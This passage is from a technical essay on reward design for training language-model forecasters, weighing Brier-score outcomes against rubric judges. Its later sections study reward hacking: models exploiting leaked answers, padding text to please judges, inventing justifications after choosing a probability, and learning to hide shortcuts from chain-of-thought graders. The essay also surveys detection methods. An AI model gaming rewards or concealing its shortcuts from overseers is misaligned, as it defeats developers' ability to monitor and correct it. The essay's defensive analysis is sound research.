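so the weight cancels. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The amplified advantages were about equally large in all three runs, and the agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. In the typical collapse, the agents predicted their observations almost perfectly and accomplished nothing. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents without the extra reward.

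Forecasting is less vulnerable because Brier scores usually differ within a group. But if training makes a model's rollouts agree more closely on their probabilities, the outcome rewards will vary less, and the rubric will have more influence even though its weight is fixed. Under the formula for λ, it should have less.

One remedy is to standardise the components before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group, so that the chosen weights again determine how much each reward counts. But for a forecaster, this would bring back the overconfidence that Ye and colleagues traced to dividing Brier rewards by a spread that depends on the outcome.

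*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing rewards by their standard deviation magnifies noise when the rewards are unreliable and close together. If the rubric scores of four rollouts differ by one point out of 30 because the judge was slightly inconsistent, standardising them makes that inconsistency affect training as much as a large difference in scores would.

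A safer method is to divide each component by a constant, such as its average standard deviation within groups across the training set. The constant doesn't depend on the outcome, so it doesn't distort the forecasts. If Brier rewards typically vary by 0.05 within a group and rubric scores by 0.15, a developer who wants the rubric to have a fifth of the outcome's influence would set its weight to 0.2 × 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.07. The developer would need to recalculate the weight as training changes both spreads.

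### Fitting rubric scores to outcomes

Giving the rubric and outcome scores equal spreads doesn't ensure that a rubric point has the right weight. A developer could estimate that weight from old rollouts on resolved questions by measuring how much the Brier score improves, on average, as the rubric score rises. The comparison should be between rollouts on the same question, because GRPO compares them that way. If raising the rubric score from 0 to 1 goes with a Brier improvement of 0.2, a rollout that scores 0.1 higher on the rubric should get 0.02 more reward. Echo's rubric search uses outcomes more coarsely, to choose criteria rather than to weight each point.

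The fit needs many questions. Suppose two rollouts on the same question typically differ by 0.1 in rubric score, and luck typically moves the difference in their Brier scores by 0.2. With n questions, the standard error of the estimated value is about 0.2/(0.1 × √n), or 2/√n. Distinguishing a true value of 0.2 from zero, with a margin of two standard errors, requires about 400 questions, and a true value of 0.1 requires about 1,600. Estimating separate values for SEIPH's five dimensions would require more, especially if rollouts that score well on one dimension tend to score well on the others.

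Fitting moves a rubric closer to the calibration that the DeepForecaster theorem assumes, but only on average. Two segments with 24 points would still get the same reward if the model found the decisive document in one and nothing in the other. The fit also describes the model that produced the old rollouts. Once training has taught the model to earn rubric points, a point may no longer mean the same thing, so the developer would have to repeat the fit on newly resolved questions.

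A simpler option, which might work just as well, is to use the same outcomes to fit a calibrator that corrects a model's probabilities after it has made them. Xu and colleagues report that their calibrator outperformed fine-tuning for forecasting, and warn that training can be credited with fixing a distortion that a calibrator could have fixed. A fair test of a fitted rubric would include a calibrator for comparison.

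No published study appears to have compared different rubric weights on a forecasting task. Chandak and colleagues compared rewards that all depend only on the resolved answer. Wang varied the weight of an extra reward, but not for forecasters.

Such a comparison would need a large test set. Under MacKay's formula for the role of luck in score differences, 400 questions are enough to detect a Brier difference of 0.01 between versions of a model whose forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, and 1,600 are enough to detect a difference of 0.005. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

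Trying many weights makes it harder to identify the best one. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestant never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, while some of the many less accurate ones happened to err in the direction of the outcomes. Versions of one model trained with different weights would share more of their errors than these contestants did, so the effect should be weaker. Even so, a developer who tries twenty weights should test the winner again on new questions.

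## Do higher-scored rationales come with more accurate forecasts?

A rubric should count toward the reward only if reasoning that scores higher on it tends to come with more accurate forecasts. This is usually the case in large collections of forecasts, but training depends on a narrower relationship, which these collections can't show.

### Three correlations

Reasoning scores can go with accuracy in three ways:

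- between forecasters, when the people or models with higher average reasoning scores are also more accurate on average
- between questions, when the questions that attract high-scoring rationales are also the ones that forecasters get right
- between attempts, when one model tries the same question several times and its higher-scored attempts have better forecasts

GRPO depends on the correlation between rationale scores and forecast accuracy across attempts at the same question. Subtracting the group's average reward removes whatever those attempts share, including the model's general ability and the question's difficulty.

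Rationale scores and forecast accuracy can correlate across questions simply because some questions are easier than others. A question about next month's interest rate comes with official statistics and professional forecasts, so almost any rationale will cite good sources. If the true probability is 95%, a forecast of 95% also has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast on a coin toss. The interest rate question would have better-looking rationales and more accurate forecasts, even if every forecaster reasoned equally well about both questions.

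A correlation across forecasters can be just as misleading. Suppose three models forecast an event whose true probability is 70%. Each model makes four attempts, one for every combination of its two rubric scores and two forecasts.

| Model | Rubric scores | Forecasts | Average rubric score | Average expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 and 0.4 | 30% and 40% | 0.3 | 0.335 |
| Medium | 0.5 and 0.7 | 50% and 60% | 0.6 | 0.235 |
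| Large | 0.8 and 1.0 | 60% and 70% | 0.9 | 0.215 |

Across the three models, the average rubric score has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, but among any one model's attempts the correlation is zero. If a developer trains the medium model with GRPO on this rubric, the two attempts that scored 0.7 become more likely. One of them forecast 50% and the other 60%, so the model will learn to score 0.7 every time while its average expected Brier score stays at 0.235.

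### Rationales from forecasting tournaments

The most detailed evidence comes from human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score the written rationales from two forecasting studies and compared the scores with accuracy.

Their main data come from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used 55,463 forecasts on yes/no questions about world affairs, each with the forecaster's first rationale on that question. Half of these rationales had 35 words or fewer. The other dataset, from the Team Dynamics experiment, has 61,796 rationales from 3,143 forecasters on 24 questions. Those questions resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data end, so the answers could not have been in that data.

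GPT-4o looked for 60 patterns in each rationale and scored each one 0, 1 or 2. The patterns fall into six families:

- bias and emotion, such as relying on gut feeling or noticing only evidence for one side
- analysis, such as using base rates or comparing scenarios
- discipline, such as attending to deadlines and matching the forecast to the rationale
- sourcing, such as checking whether a source is credible
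- framing, such as giving concrete facts or weighing opposing views
- attitude to uncertainty, such as open-mindedness or guessing

Ten patterns were too rare to use. Among the others, causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the ACE rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. A regression on accuracy then combined the pattern scores into a single quality score. Unlike SEIPH, this score is a rubric with weights fitted to outcomes.

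Karvetski and colleagues also had human ratings of the rationales. In ACE's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 rationales on a five-point scale, following a checklist from the winning team's training. In Team Dynamics, participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. The table shows how strongly each measure is associated with accuracy.

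| Dataset | Measure of the rationale | Correlation across forecasts | Correlation across forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | GPT-4o patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| ACE | Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| ACE, rated rationales only | GPT-4o patterns | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ACE, rated rationales only | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Team Dynamics | GPT-4o patterns, with weights from ACE | 0.16 | 0.46 |
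| Team Dynamics | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 is stronger than it looks, because each forecast is scored against only one outcome, so luck affects the score. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70% and the crowd always forecasts 70%. Half the individual forecasts are 70% and the other half are 50%, and a perfect rubric gives a score of 1 to the 70% forecasts and 0 to the 50% forecasts. The correlation between the rubric's scores and the forecasts' Brier scores, measured against the crowd's, would be only 0.15. The real forecasts probably included errors bigger than 20 points, which would raise the maximum correlation. Averaging many forecasts by the same person removes much of the luck, which is one reason the correlations across forecasters are much higher.

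#### What the tournament correlations mix together

The accuracy measures used for both datasets largely remove differences between questions. In ACE, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the question. In Team Dynamics, where people forecast a range for a number, the researchers ranked each forecast's accuracy against the others on the same question.

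The analysis could not remove differences between people in the same way. Each person wrote only one rationale per question, so none of the correlations in the table compare one person's repeated attempts at the same question. The correlations across forecasts combine two effects: some people are better at both writing rationales and forecasting, and a given person may forecast better when their rationale is better.

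Rationale scores seem to carry some information about the particular forecast, not only about the forecaster. When Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights on one ACE season and tested them on the next, a rationale's own score had an average correlation of 0.16 with the accuracy of its forecast, compared with 0.11 for the writer's average score. But a person who writes a weak rationale about Korean diplomacy may simply know little about Korea. Rollouts from one model start with the same knowledge, so a rubric that detects ignorance of a subject would be less able to distinguish between them.

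In ACE, the length of a rationale (the square root of its word count) had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast, less than 0.01 in absolute value. Across forecasters, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.24. Averaging out luck can't explain this gap, since it raised the correlation for the GPT-4o patterns less than threefold. A better explanation is that the accuracy measure for forecasters covers the whole life of a question and rewards people who update, while the measure for single forecasts covers only the first forecast. People who write more may also update more. A rubric that rewarded length would therefore identify diligent forecasters but wouldn't help rank a model's attempts.

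The human raters still tended to rate longer ACE rationales higher, with a correlation of 0.62 between length and average rating. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the pattern that mattered most for accuracy in a regression on the same rationales. The raters didn't agree much with one another either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of raters averaged 0.24, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.59 when they scored the patterns.

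The comparison between GPT-4o and the human raters was not quite even, however, because GPT-4o saw both the forecast probability and the rationale, while the ACE raters saw only the rationale. Agreement between the forecast and the rationale had the largest positive weight in the score for single forecasts, and the ACE raters couldn't check it without seeing the probability. This may explain part of GPT-4o's lead of 0.23 to 0.07. In Team Dynamics, the human ratings did slightly better than GPT-4o on single forecasts. If the score were used in a reward, its negative weight on extreme confidence would push forecasts towards 50%.

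#### Better at finding bad reasoning than good

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the ACE forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score. Relative to the crowd, the average Brier score improved by 0.09 across the lowest three groups, but by only 0.01 across the middle three and 0.02 across the top three.

They also took the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the 10 or 20 with the best-scored rationales, and combined those into a crowd forecast. This was little better than using all 30, especially when they combined forecasts by taking the median. Choosing people by their average rationale scores worked better. Ranking forecasts on one question is close to how a rubric would be used in GRPO, except that these forecasts came from different people.

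I think this is a reason to use a rubric for catching serious faults. If most of a model's rollouts already score above the bottom third, the differences between their scores may have little to do with accuracy, but standard GRPO will still amplify them. A penalty for fabricating a source would not have this problem.

All these results are correlations. A randomly assigned course in probability raised the ACE forecasters' scores for statistical reasoning, use of facts and good forecasting practice, so people can learn these reasoning patterns. This doesn't show that the patterns make forecasts better, because a course could improve the writing and the forecasts separately.

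### Evidence scores and causal graphs

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, provide similar evidence for AI agents. Their test has 345 resolved questions, 97 from Polymarket and 248 from news articles. For each, the agent gets a simulated date, and the software hides every article published on or after it. The agent then receives three separate scores:

- outcome quality, measured mainly by whether the answer was right, with Brier and logarithmic scores as well
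- evidence quality, the share of its sources that also appear in a reference collection
- reasoning quality, the share of the five most important events that appear in its causal graph, a diagram of dated events and their effects on one another

Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions and discarded every case in which the question opened before the model's training data ended, which left 525 model-question pairs.

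| What the agent could do | Right answers | Evidence score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | | |
| Draw a causal graph without searching | 56.6% | | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | |
| Search and draw a causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |

When agents could search and draw graphs, their evidence scored higher on correct forecasts than on incorrect ones (62.6% against 48.0%), and they recovered more of the important events (10.8% against 8.0%). But all six models got fewer questions right with search and graphs than with search alone, and all six had worse Brier scores, though GPT-5.4's changed by only 0.001. The models answered many of the same questions, so their results aren't independent, but the figures give little sign that drawing graphs helped.

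An agent gets a reasoning score here only if it draws a graph, so adding that score to the reward would push the model towards the set-up with graphs, which had 64.4% accuracy, and away from the one without, which had 68.8%. But among the six models that drew graphs after searching, those with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of about 0.6), though this may be because better models draw better graphs. Trade-R1's models reasoned fairly consistently about US shares but trailed the index after adjusting for risk.

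Chi and colleagues suggest that agents find relevant evidence but fail to turn it into a good probability. That would fit the results from outcome training, where most of the improvement came from that second step. Building a graph may also have distracted the agents from searching, since the evidence score fell too.

The comparison between correct and incorrect forecasts pools six models and many questions, so part of the difference may come from well-covered questions that were easy to answer. The difference also varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro's sources scored 74.4% when its forecasts were correct and 45.3% when they were wrong, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's sources scored slightly higher when its forecasts were wrong.

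The other weakness is that the reference graphs were made with hindsight. After each question resolved, an agent that knew the answer collected articles, explained why things had turned out that way and drew the graph. It was probably more likely to collect articles that pointed towards the actual result. A forecaster that happened to read those articles would get a better evidence score and also lean towards the right answer, even if its research was no better. In the example of the bill that failed by one vote, the most important event in the reference graph might be two supporters missing their train. A careful forecaster could not have known about that and would lose credit for leaving it out.

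Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When the agents searched without drawing graphs, the gap between right and wrong answers was only 2.2 points, even though the reference collection was the same. Human reviewers also found mistakes in the references, accepting 336 of 492 events and rejecting 113 as fabricated, wrongly dated or unsupported by the cited article. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as approximate references and not as the true causes.

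### Do reasoning errors matter?

The DeepForecaster researchers studied 150 rollouts on 30 live Polymarket questions and found that faulty rollouts were right about as often as sound ones. The errors, which they verified by hand, included overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* concludes that outcomes cannot reveal such errors and therefore argues for a rubric.

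The result could also mean that these errors made no difference to accuracy. An agent might exaggerate one article and still reach a sensible probability because the rest of its evidence was sound. In that case, a rubric that penalised the exaggeration would make the reasoning tidier without changing the forecasts.

A single outcome can't show whether the reasoning behind a forecast was bad, but an error that makes forecasts worse on average will show up in the Brier scores over enough questions. So the finding can support the case for a rubric only if the sample was too small to reveal a real loss of accuracy.

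The test may well have been too weak to show whether higher-scored rationales come with more accurate forecasts. All the rollouts on a question share one outcome, so 150 rollouts on 30 questions carry much less information than 150 separate forecasts. Counting right answers also misses errors that move a forecast from 70% to 90%, since both are on the same side of 50%.

A better test would compare the Brier scores of faulty and sound rollouts by the same model on each question. Suppose there is one of each per question, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 points. By MacKay's formula, an error would have to worsen the Brier score by about 0.07 for the difference to reach two standard errors over 30 questions. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 400 questions, and a difference of 0.01 about 1,600. If the two kinds of rollout still scored the same, to within a small margin,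 the errors would be close to harmless for accuracy. If the faulty ones scored worse, a rubric that caught the errors would be useful.

Even then, careless rollouts might contain more errors and also do less research, and the missing research could be what makes their forecasts less accurate. A developer could separate the two effects by correcting the error and having the model forecast again from otherwise identical notes.

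The training results indirectly test whether higher-scored attempts at the same question tend to be more accurate, since GRPO on rubric scores can be expected to improve forecasts only if they do. DeepForecaster's gains from GRPO are too small to settle this, but PPO's larger gain on ForecastBench suggests that SEIPH scores carry some information about accuracy, at least when the judge scores each segment.

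Errors in a rationale matter even when the forecast's probability is good, because an invented fact can mislead someone who reads the rationale before making a decision.

### Holding human forecasters to account

The closest human precedent for a hybrid reward is an experiment from the Good Judgment Project. Earlier psychological research had suggested that people judge worse when they are held accountable for results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) tested this over ten months with more than a thousand forecasters. They randomly assigned each person to be accountable for accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, both or neither.

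Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who weren't. Accountability for outcomes improved accuracy more than accountability for process, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively, and people who read their explanations became more accurate. The hybrid group, accountable for both, forecast better than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

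Because Chang and colleagues assigned people at random, their experiment is better evidence about cause and effect than the correlations between rationales and accuracy. It supports including outcomes in the reward. It gives much weaker support to the idea that adding a process score makes forecasts more accurate, since the hybrid group was more accurate than the process accountability group but not more accurate than the outcome accountability group.

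The tournament ratings suggest why process accountability did less for accuracy. If the process group was held to the same checklist that the ACE raters used, it was working towards a score that correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts. A checklist whose scores correlated more strongly with accuracy might have worked better.

The benefits of accountability may also depend on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, who co-authored the experiment, reports studies in which accountability generally did not help on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of chance. It sometimes made performance worse, although certain kinds of accountability helped in some settings.

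People also respond to accountability differently from how a model responds to a reward. A forecaster who expects an evaluation can decide from the first day to work harder or write more defensively, which a model trained with GRPO can't do. The human result about readers probably carries over to models most easily. If users need to learn from the explanations as well as receive a probability, a developer has a reason to score the reasoning even if the forecasts don't improve.

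## How trained models game outcomes and rubrics

GRPO reinforces whatever raises the reward, including shortcuts that improve neither the forecast nor the research behind it. The main shortcuts are finding out the answer, which raises the outcome reward, and writing what the judge tends to score highly, which raises the rubric score. Combining the two rewards discourages a shortcut only if it lowers one part of the reward by more than it raises the other. The combination can also create a new shortcut. In Trade-R1, simply multiplying returns by reasoning scores gave poor reasoning a higher reward on losing trades, because a lower score shrank the negative return.

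### Leaked answers

Lee and colleagues explain that answers can leak to a forecasting model in two ways. The model's training data may include the outcome because the event happened before the data's cutoff, or a search may return an article written after the event. Both kinds of leak inflated early claims that language models could forecast nearly as well as the best humans.

Leaks do more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns to look for them. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%. A forecaster that reports 70% scores −0.21 on average, while a model that has found the result scores close to 0. If one training question in 20 has a findable answer, learning to search for answers raises the average reward by about 0.01, as much as correcting a 10-point error on every question. But searching for answers doesn't help on questions that are still open.

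Adding a rubric doesn't necessarily discourage a model from using leaked outcomes. SEIPH gives credit for current, authoritative sources that bear directly on the event, and an article announcing the result fits that description, so SEIPH needs its separate rule that using a leaked outcome is a fatal error. Suppose a developer adds SEIPH to the negative Brier score with a weight of 0.2, and a rollout would normally score 0.7 on it. Using a leak raises the outcome reward by about 0.21. If the judge notices, the rubric score drops to −1, which lowers the total reward by 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34. Using leaks therefore still increases the expected reward unless the judge catches at least 62% of them.

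It is safer to train on questions that are still open. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* takes a similar precaution in testing, excluding three models from its ForecastBench comparison because they finished after the submission deadline, when a search might have turned up the results.

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers who need older questions use events that models remember poorly, such as which of two research ideas did better on a benchmark. They cite a study in which untrained agents did no better than chance at this, while a trained model chose correctly 77% of the time on pairs from after its training data ended. Nobody knows yet whether such practice improves forecasting in general. They also suggest writing fictional news articles that lead to the opposite of the real result, so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. They haven't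 tested this, and a model might learn to recognise the fictional articles.

### Habits that fit one period

Outcome-based rewards can also reinforce habits that work only for a while. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may forecast badly in a recession. Suppose an indicator improves 70% of the time in the boom and 40% of the time in the recession. A model that has learned to answer 70% will have an expected Brier score in the recession that is 0.09 worse than if it had answered 40%.

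More training questions from the boom would only strengthen the habit, and testing the model on other questions from the same months wouldn't reveal it. Training on older periods would help, but the model may remember those outcomes. A rubric could reward base rates that span several business cycles, but the judge would have to check the dates, because a model could also present a figure from the last two good years as a base rate.

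### Right answers from unsound steps

The clearest study of this problem comes from mathematics. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Many of the model's correct answers came from invalid solutions. The "miracle steps" in the title are jumps to the correct result with no derivation. In one example, a wrong equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct answer, x = 73.

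Memorized answers probably explain some of these jumps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. They included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where correct answers had other flaws.

Mang and colleagues then trained the same starting model with a rubric instead. A reward model scored each whole solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that problem. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to more detailed working.

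These figures may overstate the rubric's benefit. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, supplied the scores used to train the reward model, and judged which final solutions were sound. Human checkers agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time and found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. But the count of miracle steps excludes solutions that Gemini had given full marks, so it would omit any that had successfully gamed the rubric.

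The human labels suggest a smaller improvement. Among the correct answers that people checked, 33% from the rubric-trained model had flawed reasoning (153 of 457), compared with 38% from the outcome-trained model (152 of 403). That difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

Mang and colleagues also trained a model with a reward weighted three-quarters on the rubric and one-quarter on the outcome, but they report only how long its responses became. Their results therefore support scoring the reasoning in mathematics but do not show whether a mixture would have done better.

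The memory test would also work for forecasters. A developer could have a model answer its training questions without search or reasoning. If it did much better on them than on equally hard questions that resolved later, it would probably be remembering the outcomes.

### Writing for the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of real quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Gaming occurs when training raises the score through the biases while quality stays level or falls. The biases the paper lists include preferences for long answers, flattery and statements that the answer itself is good.

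In a forecast, the equivalents would be a confident tone or a stock phrase such as "the base rate for events like this is about 30%". SEIPH gives credit for anchoring a probability in a base rate. Its judge has instructions not to reward the rubric's vocabulary, but the judge still has to distinguish a base rate that shaped the forecast from one the model merely mentioned.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them with an ordinary additive rubric. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

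If a forecasting rubric were as easy to inflate, those 7.3 points would add about 0.015 to the reward at a rubric weight of 0.2. A model would gain less, 0.01, from correcting a 10-point error in its forecast. The outcome part of the reward, the Brier score, wouldn't penalize the padding, because an empty mention leaves the probability unchanged.

#### When the rubric score rises and quality falls

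The same study then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this kind of reward. On HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, the model's score on the usual case-by-case criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which were never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same model graded both, so a difference between graders doesn't explain the gap.

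In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Trained answers were also four times as long as before training, but length is only a symptom, since cutting them by 42% didn't improve the physicians' score.

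A judge's mistakes can cause a similar split. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports training a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three outside judges.

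With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the outside judges' scores levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the outside judges on 83% of medical criteria, which a developer might have thought good enough.

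No comparable experiment exists for forecasters, but the DeepForecaster models' responses grew by 13.9% after PPO training and 24.3% after GRPO training, even though the judge had instructions not to reward length. The PPO model used its tools about as often as before, roughly 15 times per rollout, and about nine-tenths of its extra text was reasoning.

The added text could be better reasoning or padding, and the forecast results don't show which. GRPO added more text than PPO and improved the ForecastBench score less, but the researchers measured length on FutureX, where GRPO did slightly better than PPO. A direct test would remove the extra reasoning, have the model forecast again from what remained, and compare the Brier scores.

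#### Reasons found after the number

A model can also choose a probability first and then find arguments for it. Mang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models biased towards an answer invented plausible justifications for it. Such a rationale can meet the criterion that the probability follows from the evidence, because the model has chosen the evidence to fit. An outcome reward won't discourage this if the probability scores well.

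A developer could delete the fact the rationale treats as decisive and have the model forecast again from otherwise identical notes. If the probability doesn't change, that fact probably wasn't the reason for the original forecast. This test takes extra rollouts, so it would be more practical as an occasional audit than as part of every reward.

### The cost of grading private reasoning

Reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought before they answer, which developers can read to find out how a model reaches its answers, including whether it cheats. A forecaster might write that an article was published after the vote it is predicting and gives away the result. If a judge penalises that remark, the model can improve its reward by ignoring the article or by leaving out the remark. Leaving out the remark is the smaller change, and it would give the developer a model that still uses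 leaks but no longer mentions them.

A harsher penalty increases the benefit of hiding a shortcut. Under SEIPH, a small shortcut no longer raises expected reward once the judge catches it about 6% of the time. A model that stops mentioning the shortcut may be caught less often than that, in which case the penalty would have trained it to hide the shortcut instead of giving it up.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it does not give its automated graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A forecasting developer who followed this practice could still grade the model's searches, the pages it opens, its notebook and the rationale it submits. Those records are enough to assess many of SEIPH's criteria, including whether sources are reliable and whether the notebook matches what the model found. The DeepForecaster judge also reads the visible reasoning between searches, so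 training on its scores puts optimization pressure on that text too.

Grading only the submitted rationale reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because GRPO also makes the private reasoning that led to a well-rated rationale more probable. The exception is when the developer excludes that reasoning from the update with a gradient mask like the one Singh and colleagues used.

The submitted rationale may also stop reflecting the real basis of the forecast. For example, it might cite a careful base rate while the private reasoning relies on a headline. A developer can discover this by comparing the two, but the comparison is informative only if the private reasoning is not itself rewarded.

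### Gates and grouped criteria

The DeepForecaster paper does not test its fatal-error gate separately from the rest of the reward. The nearest evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which sorts criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a forecasting rubric has a group of three equally weighted criteria: the model mentions a base rate, finds a source for it and derives its probability from that base rate. A weak model finds a source 30% of the time and, independently, derives the probability properly 20% of the time. If the points for each criterion are added, learning to mention a base rate every time would earn the model a third of the group's points. If the group earns points only when all three criteria are met, the same change would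 earn an average of 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of them.

The researchers' edits to medical answers show the same effect. Naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points without grouping but lowered it by 0.3 with grouping. Under the full method, which also rewrites each group as a single description, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the score by 0.3 points under addition and lowered it by 5.8 under the full method.

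After training, the full method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for plain addition, and it also scored higher on the usual rubric. But the untrained model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so the full method recovered less than half of the points lost with plain addition.

A gate also depends on what the judge can detect. If the fatal error is a fabricated fact, a model could lower its risk of failing the gate by stating fewer specific facts, since vague claims are harder to refute. The rubric would need to reward specific evidence enough to offset this.

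### Checking citations against retrieved text

A program can check whether every quotation and figure in a rationale exactly matches the text that the search tools returned, and a confident tone has no effect on the result. This check would catch the invented quotations that Trading-R1's formatting rules allow. In a system like DeepForecaster, it would have to run before each fold deletes the search results.

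The evidence for this defence is indirect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorts 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In about 35% of them, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. Making the judge point to an exact passage should prevent many of these errors. In another 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. Developers could address these errors by splitting such criteria up. The rest came from loose matching, such as accepting a related but different concept.

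None of these studies measures how citation checking alone affects a trained forecaster. Citation checking can confirm that a quotation is accurate but not that it is relevant, so a model could learn to surround its forecast with true statements that have no bearing on the event.

### A judge kept out of training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model is gaming its training judge. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, on a kind of task that training didn't cover. If the training judge were merely too generous by a constant amount, the gap between the two judges' scores wouldn't grow. A widening gap therefore suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers.

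The second judge needs different criteria as well as a different underlying model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, only judges that used the rubric rated even the model trained with the strong judge above the original model. Judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

One outside judge may not be enough to tell whether training improved a model's answers. In the science tests in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. A developer's conclusion could therefore have depended on which judge they used. In forecasting, developers can use resolved questions to settle such a disagreement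 about accuracy.

### When to stop training

Gaming does not show up in the training reward. In all four main runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, even when the outside judges' scores had peaked around the middle of training.

The same study describes a signal that takes little compute and needs no outside judge. The researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked. Nobody has tried this on a forecaster, and the gap tracks quality as the rubric defines it, which may not be accuracy.

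A forecasting developer can stop training when rubric scores keep rising but Brier scores on newly resolved questions do not improve. This is the most direct safeguard, because padding can't lower a Brier score and the model can't have seen the answers. However, the comparison is noisy. By MacKay's formula, the difference in Brier score between two checkpoints whose forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.005 over 400 questions.

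If the model improves by 0.005 between checks, a check on 400 questions will still show no improvement about 16% of the time. DeepForecaster's reinforcement learning took 136 updates, so checking every 20 updates would mean about seven checks. If each check used fresh questions, stopping at the first one that showed no improvement would end an improving run early about 70% of the time. Waiting for two such checks in a row would reduce that to about 13%.

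Seven checks of this size would need 2,800 questions, which would take three months to collect at the 30 a day that Polymarket-Sim draws. A developer could instead finish the run, have all the saved checkpoints forecast the same 400 open questions, and keep the last checkpoint before the Brier score stopped improving. That would waste some computing time, but collecting the questions would take only about two weeks. The chosen checkpoint would still need a final test on other questions.
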